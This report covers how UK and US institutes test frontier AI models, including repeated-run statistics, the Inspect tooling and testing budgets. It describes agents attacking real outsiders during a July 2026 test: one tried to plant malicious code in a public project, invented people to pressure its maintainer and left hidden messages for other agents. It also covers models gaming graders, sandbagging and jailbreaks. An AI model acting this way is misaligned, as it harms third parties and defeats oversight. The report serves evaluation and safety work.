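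### Building a contained environment

In a cyber test, the model works as an *agent*, which means it uses software tools and takes many steps without asking a person. Testers run it in a *sandbox*, an environment separated from their other systems, so that it attacks only targets that are part of the exercise. AISI uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers, as sandboxes.

The main choice is what the agent may reach from inside the test environment. A real attacker can use the internet and download tools, so a test without internet access may underestimate the danger. But internet access also gives a model whose safeguards are off a route to other people's computers. AISI allowed it for the cyber ranges to make the tests realistic, with consequences described below.

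A sandbox can also leak information to the agent. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which an open-source agent, despite countermeasures, named the institute, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Such leaks can affect test results as well as security, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Getting the model's best performance

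Testers next decide how much help and computing power the model gets. AISI had the developer's cyber filters switched off and gave each run on "The Last Ones" up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is partly a result of that limit, because the model was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens and AISI expected it to do better with more.

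Unequal token budgets can also make progress look faster than it is. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million tokens per run, and several other models had fewer runs at the higher budget than at the lower one. The fairest comparison between old and new models is at 10 million tokens, though this hides some of what the new models can do.

A larger budget will not help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but a tester who finds no sign of it still can't be sure that the model performed as well as it could.

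### Repeating the runs

The same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next because its words and actions are partly random. Testers therefore repeat each task and must decide how many times. Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 runs suggest a success rate of 30%, but 10 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The Wilson interval gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, its limits are:

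(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the centre of the interval is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the model might finish the attack in anywhere from about 11% to 60% of attempts.

In May 2026 a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is double the earlier success rate, and the new version may well be better, but these runs alone don't show it. The interval for the new result runs from about 31% to 83% and overlaps widely with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, and together completed 9 of the 20 runs, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time.

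To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way, testers need about 96 runs. This is rarely practical when runs are long and expensive, so it makes sense to add runs where the result is most uncertain. The interval also covers only chance variation between runs of the same exercise. It doesn't show how the model would do on a different network, however many times testers run it on this one.

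Ten runs are enough to answer some questions. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound on capability. Failures prove much less. A model that succeeds in one run out of five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures don't rule out an ability that an attacker could use by making more attempts.

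### Scoring the runs and reading the transcripts

A capture-the-flag exercise is easy to score because the model either submits the hidden text or doesn't. Advice on growing a virus is harder to score because a confident answer can contain a mistake that would make the procedure fail and that only a specialist would notice. Testers can have specialists grade the answers, which is slow, or use a second model, which is fast but needs checking against human judgments.

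Even an objective score can mislead. A model that retrieves the flag by a route the designers didn't intend may not have the skill the exercise was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers read the *transcripts*, the records of what the model wrote and did, to find such cases and also cases where a model failed because the exercise was broken. When a run fills millions of tokens, testers can't read every transcript in full, so AISI combines automated searches with reading by experts. Testers must also decide whether an unexpected route counts as a success, and there is a good argument for counting it if it would work against a real company.

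### Testing the safeguards separately

For the safeguard test, a different team restores the model's safeguards and tries to get around them. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, publicly available methods for doing this, called *jailbreaks*, worked in most cases. AISI noted that other models had similar weaknesses.

Testers now usually measure a model's safeguards by how much effort it takes to jailbreak them. In AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5, the red team, who act as attackers, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). That is a short time, but the red team are experts who break safeguards professionally. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described the team using an automated attack to get another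 chatbot to provide instructions for making anthrax, and reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

Testers also have to check the version that customers will use. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. The published result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had already changed.

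### When the test itself does harm

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. An agent in a cyber test had been acting against real people on the internet. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases only narrowly avoided harm, and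 that this depended on somebody being alert.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate decisions to misbehave. But Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, about a fifth, which is too many to dismiss as a one-off. A confidence interval around that fifth would be misleading because the formula assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. This also makes the runs an unreliable measure of capability, since a later agent may have succeeded with an earlier one's help.

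AISI's own choices contributed to the incident:

- It had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope.
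- Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists this among five possible factors in AISI's technical report.
- AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring caught it.

These mistakes don't explain everything, because in some runs agents went outside the exercise despite correct instructions. AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up analysis on 23 October, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarised both. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model frequently acknowledged the possible harm, but its reasoning also treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing. Anthropic restarted the model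 from a particular point in the original transcript, and it began the attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays. The gap is evidence of a real difference between the models, but the 83% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use, because each replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, after making three changes that its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It now controls internet access more tightly, and testers have to justify it instead of having it by default. It monitors runs as they happen and can block an action that goes out of bounds. Test designers must now assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions,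 and must check that the intended solution works. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes, and its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

Anthropic now requires outside testers to use sandboxes without internet access, monitor runs continuously and determine whether a task is solvable, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. On 16 October CAISI and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for developers and testers. These include keeping a short list of permitted network connections, having a plan for shutting agents down, and making sure senior leaders are satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

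Testing without internet access is less realistic, but that is a reasonable trade-off for not attacking third parties. To study such attacks safely, AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation in September and found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### "Zero Energy" and the limits of a result

AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", was ready for use in November 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security. The network has three separately administered parts, for offices, system administrators and researchers. It has automated protection on individual machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

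The earlier range, "The Last Ones", contains a route that its designers planted, but "Zero Energy" does not, and the NCSC's design review found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A model therefore has to find its own route to succeed. Testers also lack the list of steps they used to give partial credit in the earlier range. To pass, a model had to produce the password record of an administrator in the research network. It started with a connection to the network but no login, and no hints beyond the objective.

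AISI ran the tests offline and monitored the models to keep them within the exercise, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported. It published the results on 1 December:

- GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The Wilson interval is about 76% to 100%.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, which gives about 74% to 100%. An infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth.
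- GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every time.

So the true success rates on this range could be well below 100%, but the difference between Sol and the two newer models is far too large to be due to chance if Sol had roughly as many runs. The results don't show which of the two Astra models has the higher success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, which many headlines gave as its time to solve the range, but a typical run took about three times as long.

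Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI builds the tests and still underestimated the models, which is a good reason to be cautious about anyone's forecasts here, including more alarming ones.

The last step is to write down the limits of a result, and AISI did this at length. OpenAI's safeguards were off. No human security team was watching the simulated network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

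The most awkward limitation was a router configuration error that let the models reach internal systems from their starting point, when they should first have had to break into the outward-facing machines. Neither model had a login, but both in effect started inside the network. AISI's checks had missed the error. It weakens the claim that the range had no planted route, because the designers had accidentally supplied the beginning of one. The comparison with Sol is less affected, assuming that Sol ran on the same faulty network.

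AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. This is right about the models' skill under the test conditions, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could all improve the results. But the findings are not a floor on what the models could do to a real company, because the missing defenders and the router error both made the attack easier. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

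Timing was another limit. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its mid-November release, but the public learned the results about two weeks after the launch. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to correct the router in the next version of the range and use two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This will let AISI measure separately how well a model breaks in and what it can do once inside.

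## Test software and methods the institutes have published

Many choices in a pre-deployment test, such as how many attempts a model gets and what it can reach on the internet, are settings in a program. AISI has published its program, Inspect, as open-source software that anyone can run or change. CAISI runs its own evaluations on Inspect, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Both institutes have also published methods for checking whether a test measured what they intended.

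### How Inspect runs a test

An Inspect test has a *dataset* of questions with their expected answers, a *solver*, the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and a *scorer*, which compares that answer with the expected one. Tests of agents also need *tools*, such as a command line, and a sandbox to use them in.

AISI's guide to Inspect includes a capture-the-flag task that takes about twenty lines of code. Suppose that one question in its dataset concerns a computer with a hidden file, and that the file contains the flag "pelican-42". The test would run like this:

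1. Inspect starts the sandbox, here a Docker container, which works like a small separate computer.
2. The solver tells the model that it is a capture-the-flag player and should explore the system and find the flag.
3. The model asks to list the files. Inspect runs the command in the container and returns the result, and the model chooses its next command. This repeats for as long as the model keeps working.
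4. The model submits an answer. If it is wrong, the model can try again, up to three attempts in all.
5. The scorer checks whether the answer contains "pelican-42", and Inspect saves the score with the transcript.

The same model would probably score lower on the same questions if a tester allowed one attempt instead of three. Testers who share their code can spot this difference in the attempt limit, but nobody could spot it from the published percentages alone.

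Text matching can't reliably grade the answers to some questions. In another example from AISI's documentation, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model being tested has to say where she will look for it. It could mention the pantry but still answer that she will look in the bucket, so this test uses a second model to grade the answer.

AISI wrote its own sandbox plugins because the existing ones were too limited. Some ran Python code securely, but AISI found that they could also keep an agent from using files or the internet. One of AISI's plugins lets testers list the internet domains a model may reach. The package also includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, so a university group or a new institute can start testing without writing everything itself.

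### Catching models that cheat

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, two CAISI researchers, published a search of the centre's old test records for cheating by models. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, regardless of the model's intentions. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

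CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave them to three reviewer models. Each reviewer received a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and the intended solution, and rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that cheating had occurred. CAISI kept the cases whose ratings averaged at least 5, and people checked every successful cheat it reported.

| Test | Task | How models cheated | Records with a successful cheat |
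|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag exercises | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in open-source software | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Removed checks, or wrote code that only worked for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploiting a known software flaw | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

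On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an infinite loop. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success.

These rates are low, but they are averages across models and only lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. CAISI traced the 0.2% in the third row to a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%. Cheating at that rate could change the order of two models with similar scores. The effect can be much larger on other tests. CAISI's *Background* cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the test questions.

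Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. A newer model could therefore have a higher cheating rate because it is better at cheating, not because it tries more often.

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites, as it explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote its instructions to models. The old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up further details of the flaw, which CAISI found too broad because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new prompt allows such downloads, bans ready-made attacks, and warns that crashing the server by means other than the flaw counts as a failure. Faulty instructions later contributed to AISI's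 incident in July 2026.

### Searching transcripts for other problems

CAISI, along with AISI, METR and others, contributed its experience to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The guide starts from a common problem in which a model did worse than expected on cyber exercises, and the testers wanted to know whether it lacked the skill or something else had gone wrong.

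The researchers collected 1,247 transcripts from four models and read a sample. In some failed runs, the agent had called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed many others, because models refuse in different ways. The researchers therefore wrote a *scanner*, a set of instructions for a second model to sort each transcript into one of four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without saying so, and persistent refusal. The second model read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

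In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, until the researchers clarified its instructions. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing a scanner's labels with human labels on a sample that includes unflagged transcripts, because checking only the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not cases the scanner missed.

They wrote the scanner in Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs. CAISI advised on Scout's features, and outside researchers have also used it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a Scout scanner that looks for answers that don't follow from a model's reasoning. Its developers tried three models as the judge and found that the choice affected the results, which supports the advice to revalidate a scanner whenever its model changes.

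Reading transcripts works less well against a model that hides what it can do. AISI tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team trained some models to underperform on purpose and gave harmless ones odd habits as distractions, and a blue team had to tell the two kinds apart.

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of five models correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to show that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing, but a method with 80% accuracy would get at most one right less than 1% of the time.

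The team had relied mainly on transcripts and on prompts meant to bring out hidden abilities, and the red team had trained its models to imitate weaker performance convincingly. When the researchers re-examined the models after the game, they had more success with *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. Probes require access to a model's internal workings, which ordinary query access does not provide. The result also may not carry over to other models, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly and a model that developed it in some other way might leave different traces.

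### Estimating uncertainty across many tasks

The Wilson interval suits repeated runs of one task. It can badly understate the uncertainty when testers use it for many tasks at once, because ten runs of one task give less information about a model's general ability than one run of each of ten tasks.

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks ten times each and passes half of the 200 runs. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. But a model that has passed a task once will often pass it again. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 200 runs are worth only about as much as

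200 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones, and the margin grows to about 16 points. A ten-point lead over another model would then be weak evidence that the first model is better.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, presented AISI's software for this problem. It uses hierarchical models, which estimate each level of a test together. A simple one for the chance *p* that a model passes a task is:

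log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = overall level + model effect + task effect

The model effect is higher for a more capable model, and the task effect is lower for a harder task. The software uses all the results to estimate how much tasks vary, so a task with only two runs gets an estimate closer to the average than its raw score is. This prevents a couple of lucky runs from counting for too much.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with other methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of runs gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between AI models that didn't exist. The main alternative, the cluster bootstrap, accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups of results. But its estimates of how much reasoning helped on an agent test were four times as sensitive to the available data as those from the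 hierarchical models.

NIST reached a similar conclusion in its report AI 800-3, which tested related statistical models on the results of 22 frontier AI models on three public benchmarks. NIST found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. AISI also uses this type of statistical model to check AI graders, which tend to favour long answers and answers from their own model family. The analysis estimates the grader's bias and the tested AI model's performance at the same time.

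As with the Wilson interval, none of this shows how a model would do on tasks unlike those in the test.

### Open tools and hidden questions

Published tools make it easier to find mistakes. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it discovered this only by reading transcripts that other testers had posted. Posted transcripts also let outsiders work out how a loophole in the same benchmark had affected its leaderboard. Without the transcripts, the outsiders would have had to repeat the tests at their own expense.

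Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, or an agent can look up the answers during the test. A developer may also train a model on similar tasks to get a better score. The best-known remedy is to publish the software and keep the questions private, which Inspect allows. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts from a representative part of a test and holding back the rest.

Hidden questions solve only part of the problem, though. The highest cheating rate in CAISI's search was on its own unpublished version of CVE-Bench, which mixed public and private tasks. A model can cheat by crashing a server even if it has never seen the answers. Fewer outsiders can look for such loopholes in a private test, so the institute has to find them itself.

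In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing models that developers volunteer. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment on hidden data and scores every model the same way. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the platform as focused on safety. The design could also be used to test for dangerous capabilities, provided that the model runs inside NIST's environment and the questions never reach the developer's servers.

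### NIST's guidance and what is still a draft

NIST's recent publications on testing are at different stages, and none of them is compulsory.

| Publication | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | First public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published report |
| AI 200-2 | How an organisation can design its own AI tests | First public draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
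| Guidance on uplift | Measuring how much a model's help adds to a person's abilities | Draft, November 2026 |
| Incident practices | AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing | Published 16 October 2026 |

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 because consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge", according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. By July 2026, before AI 800-2 was final, a best-practice document from NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, referred readers to it for advice on testing agents. Princeton University researchers asked CAISI in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to consider their findings on the reliability of agents, which an average score can easily hide.

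ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2's four-stage method, in which an organisation decides what it wants to measure and then assembles a set of tests for it. The results should be more relevant to a hospital or a bank than those of a standard benchmark, but they are harder to compare between organisations.

### The October 2026 incident practices

CAISI wrote the incident practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after a summer in which agents attacked outsiders during tests. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They also include a term for a near miss, which would fit several of the cases in AISI's July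 tests.

Some of the practices address problems that AISI had in July. Investigators should now check whether similar agents were involved and remove hidden communication channels, such as the messages that AISI's agents left for one another. Operators should monitor agents in real time, which AISI had not done. They should also plant *canaries*, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the original incident, such as by replaying it, according to National Law Review.

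Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, because simply penalising the detected behaviour might teach the model to hide it better. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, but researchers have not settled how to achieve this.

In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticised the practices. He wrote that four developers disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, but that by his own tally there were probably more than 80. He estimated that about half reached an outside party. He objected that the practices are written mainly for those who train and test agents and offer little to the organisations that agents attack, and that the definition leaves out an agent that follows instructions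 planted by an attacker.

The first complaint is partly about scope, since the agencies set out to advise developers and testers, and the practices do include notifying anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. The second complaint matters more for testing. An agent that reads a malicious web page during a test can do the same damage as one that misbehaves unprompted, and its operator needs the same controls. The distinction helps researchers understand why an agent misbehaved, but a tester shouldn't wait for that answer before shutting it down.

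Operators are also asked to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, but this too is voluntary unless another law requires a report. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will revise its general advice on computer security incidents to cover AI, and may add a part on systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction without a break-in.

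## Staff, money, computing power and time

Much of this advice takes money or staff time to follow, because someone has to repeat the runs, check the transcripts and watch the agents while they work. AISI has the resources to do far more of this than CAISI.

### Budgets

AISI has £240 million for April 2026 to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year, according to the annual report DSIT (2026) published on 14 July. That is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget for the period. The money presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the institute.

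CAISI's budget is smaller and less certain. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, Congress provided "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, with no minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials on 16 June, lists the current level as $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. The think tank IFP estimated CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for technology projects. AISI's yearly average is more than four times IFP's estimate, since a pound is worth more than a dollar.

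The administration supports a bigger CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing on 14 January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But the budget that would give CAISI another $17 million would also cut NIST's funding from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding projects that Congress had picked individually. That cut could leave fewer measurement specialists in NIST's laboratories for CAISI to borrow. As of June, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget.

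IFP also estimated what CAISI would need. A "limited" CAISI could run basic evaluations for weapons and cyber attacks, and for backdoors and propaganda in foreign models, but could do little to help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect. An "equipped" CAISI could do everything in the AI Action Plan. A House discussion draft goes further, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but it would only authorise the money. Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law.

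| Amount per year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's provision for CAISI, fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same plus part of the loan, as IFP estimated in 2026 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" CAISI |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI |
| $100 million | House discussion draft, fiscal 2027 to 2029 |

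IFP wants a larger CAISI, so its figures need some caution, but it published its method. It assumed that tests, once built, could run for many years before they needed major updates, which would let CAISI later move the people who built them to other work. AISI's experience with "Zero Energy", its hardest cyber range, suggests that this assumption is too optimistic, at least for cyber tests.

### Staff and pay

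AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026. The UK government (2025) claimed in December that its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body. DSIT did not say how many posts were vacant. It rated a department-wide skills shortage as "likely", up from "possible" a year earlier, but lowered its estimate of the damage a shortage would cause.

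NIST's budget presentation gives no staff number for CAISI, but the budget sets a rough limit. IFP estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and thought senior researchers would need more. AISI also pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider its recruitment a success. By February 2024, AISI had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. It can offer researchers early access to models from several competing companies, which no single developer can. That access may attract people for a few years, but it probably won't keep all of them once they have expertise that developers want.

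People who have built frontier models are also the most likely to have a financial interest in them, because developers pay staff partly in shares. An institute that refuses to hire them loses the people who know best how to get a model to perform. It makes more sense to hire them on condition that they sell their shares and, for a time, take no part in decisions about their former employer.

### The price of a test

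"Zero Energy" took five months to design, build and secure, and the first models that AISI tried on it after that included two that solved it. Help Net Security gives the median time and cost of a successful run, from which it is easy to work out the approximate price of ten:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median successful run | 15.4 hours, $168 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Ten such runs, one after another | About 6 days, $1,700 | About 18 days, $4,300 |

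These prices cover only the models' tokens, not the staff who built the range, the computers that simulate it, or the people who watch the runs and read the transcripts. AISI has not published the size of the team. If five people had worked on the range full time, at IFP's rate of $350,000 each per year, the five months of work would have cost about $730,000, more than 400 times the token bill for ten runs by GPT-6.2 Astra.

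Tokens are cheap for this kind of test, but skilled people and time are scarce. The 96 runs needed for a fairly precise success rate would cost only about $16,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, but they would take two months if run one after another.

Testers can save time by running several copies of the range at once. AISI must have done this when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, because twelve runs of median length take 185 hours and the test period was at most 96 hours. Two copies would have been enough at that model's typical speed. GPT-6 Astra is slower. Each copy could complete only two runs of median length in the same period, so twelve runs would need six copies. Each copy is a whole simulated network that somebody has to set up and monitor.

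Computing can still be a constraint elsewhere. The developer usually runs a closed model on its own machines, but an institute that tests an open-weight model may have to supply the hardware. Looking for hidden abilities by retraining a model takes more computing than asking it questions. IFP set aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, which comes to about $1.8 million a year for a limited CAISI and $5.7 million for an equipped one. The smaller sum would pay for more than 10,000 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy", but it would not pay for much if CAISI had to retrain large models regularly.

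### How shortages affect the results

In four days, testers can give a model sets of questions, do automated runs on an existing range and test some safeguards. AISI's red team developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. But testers cannot design a new range in four days, and they have little time to investigate a surprising result. Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra use nearly 900 million tokens. Much of that is probably text the model reread, but it is still far more than people can check by hand in four days.

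Studies with human participants are the hardest to fit into the time before a model's launch. To find out whether a model helps a beginner grow a virus, researchers have to recruit volunteers, get ethical approval, and compare people who use the model with people who don't, over days or weeks of laboratory work. AISI runs large studies of this kind, such as its research on AI persuasion, published in Science in December 2025, but it doesn't have to finish them before a launch. In "Zero Energy", AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though a person using a model is arguably closer to the most likely misuse than a model working alone.

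Institutes can prepare a human study in advance and run it on the model available at the time. When a new model arrives, the result will describe an older one, but testers can still compare the new model with it. If last year's model already helped beginners a great deal, and the new one scores higher on the same questions, testers have a reason to worry before they can repeat the study.

Tests can also take so long to build that they are out of date before anyone uses them. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the February rate, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the time a range that takes five months to build is ready. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted, according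 to Help Net Security.

AISI can still use an easy test to compare how quickly and cheaply models finish, and it plans to try "Zero Energy" on other companies' models. But two models that succeed every time get the same score, even if one is much more capable. To keep measuring the best models, AISI has to start building the next range before the current one stops distinguishing between them, which means paying people to build tests for abilities that no model yet has.

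Tight limits on tokens can also distort results. AISI calculated its 4.7-month trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy" used 73.1 million. The two figures are not directly comparable because the trend came from shorter tasks. But AISI has found that raising the limit changes both a model's measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. An institute that saves money by limiting tokens may therefore lead ministers to underestimate the pace of progress.

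Running every task the same number of times wastes computing power. AISI's open-source tool optstop continues with tasks where uncertainty is high and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. If a model has passed one task twenty times in a row and half of its attempts at another, the next run should go to the second. This loses no accuracy that matters, and it is one of the few remedies that an institute can adopt without extra funding.

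Developers also keep improving their models after a test ends. After its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's earlier ranges, including the industrial one that the first version had failed to complete. An institute therefore needs spare staff to repeat its work after publication. Without them, a team that has already moved on to another developer's launch has to choose between that launch and the retest.

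### Changes of leadership at CAISI

CAISI had two directors in the spring of 2026, and both had left by the end of July. One of them, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, held the job for four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take it. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

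A director's recent work for a company whose models he will test is a legitimate concern, but the government should deal with it before appointing him. In this case, the director had removed the most obvious conflict by giving up his equity. The episode may also deter other candidates, because a researcher at a frontier developer now has to consider that they could give up very valuable shares and lose the government job within a week.

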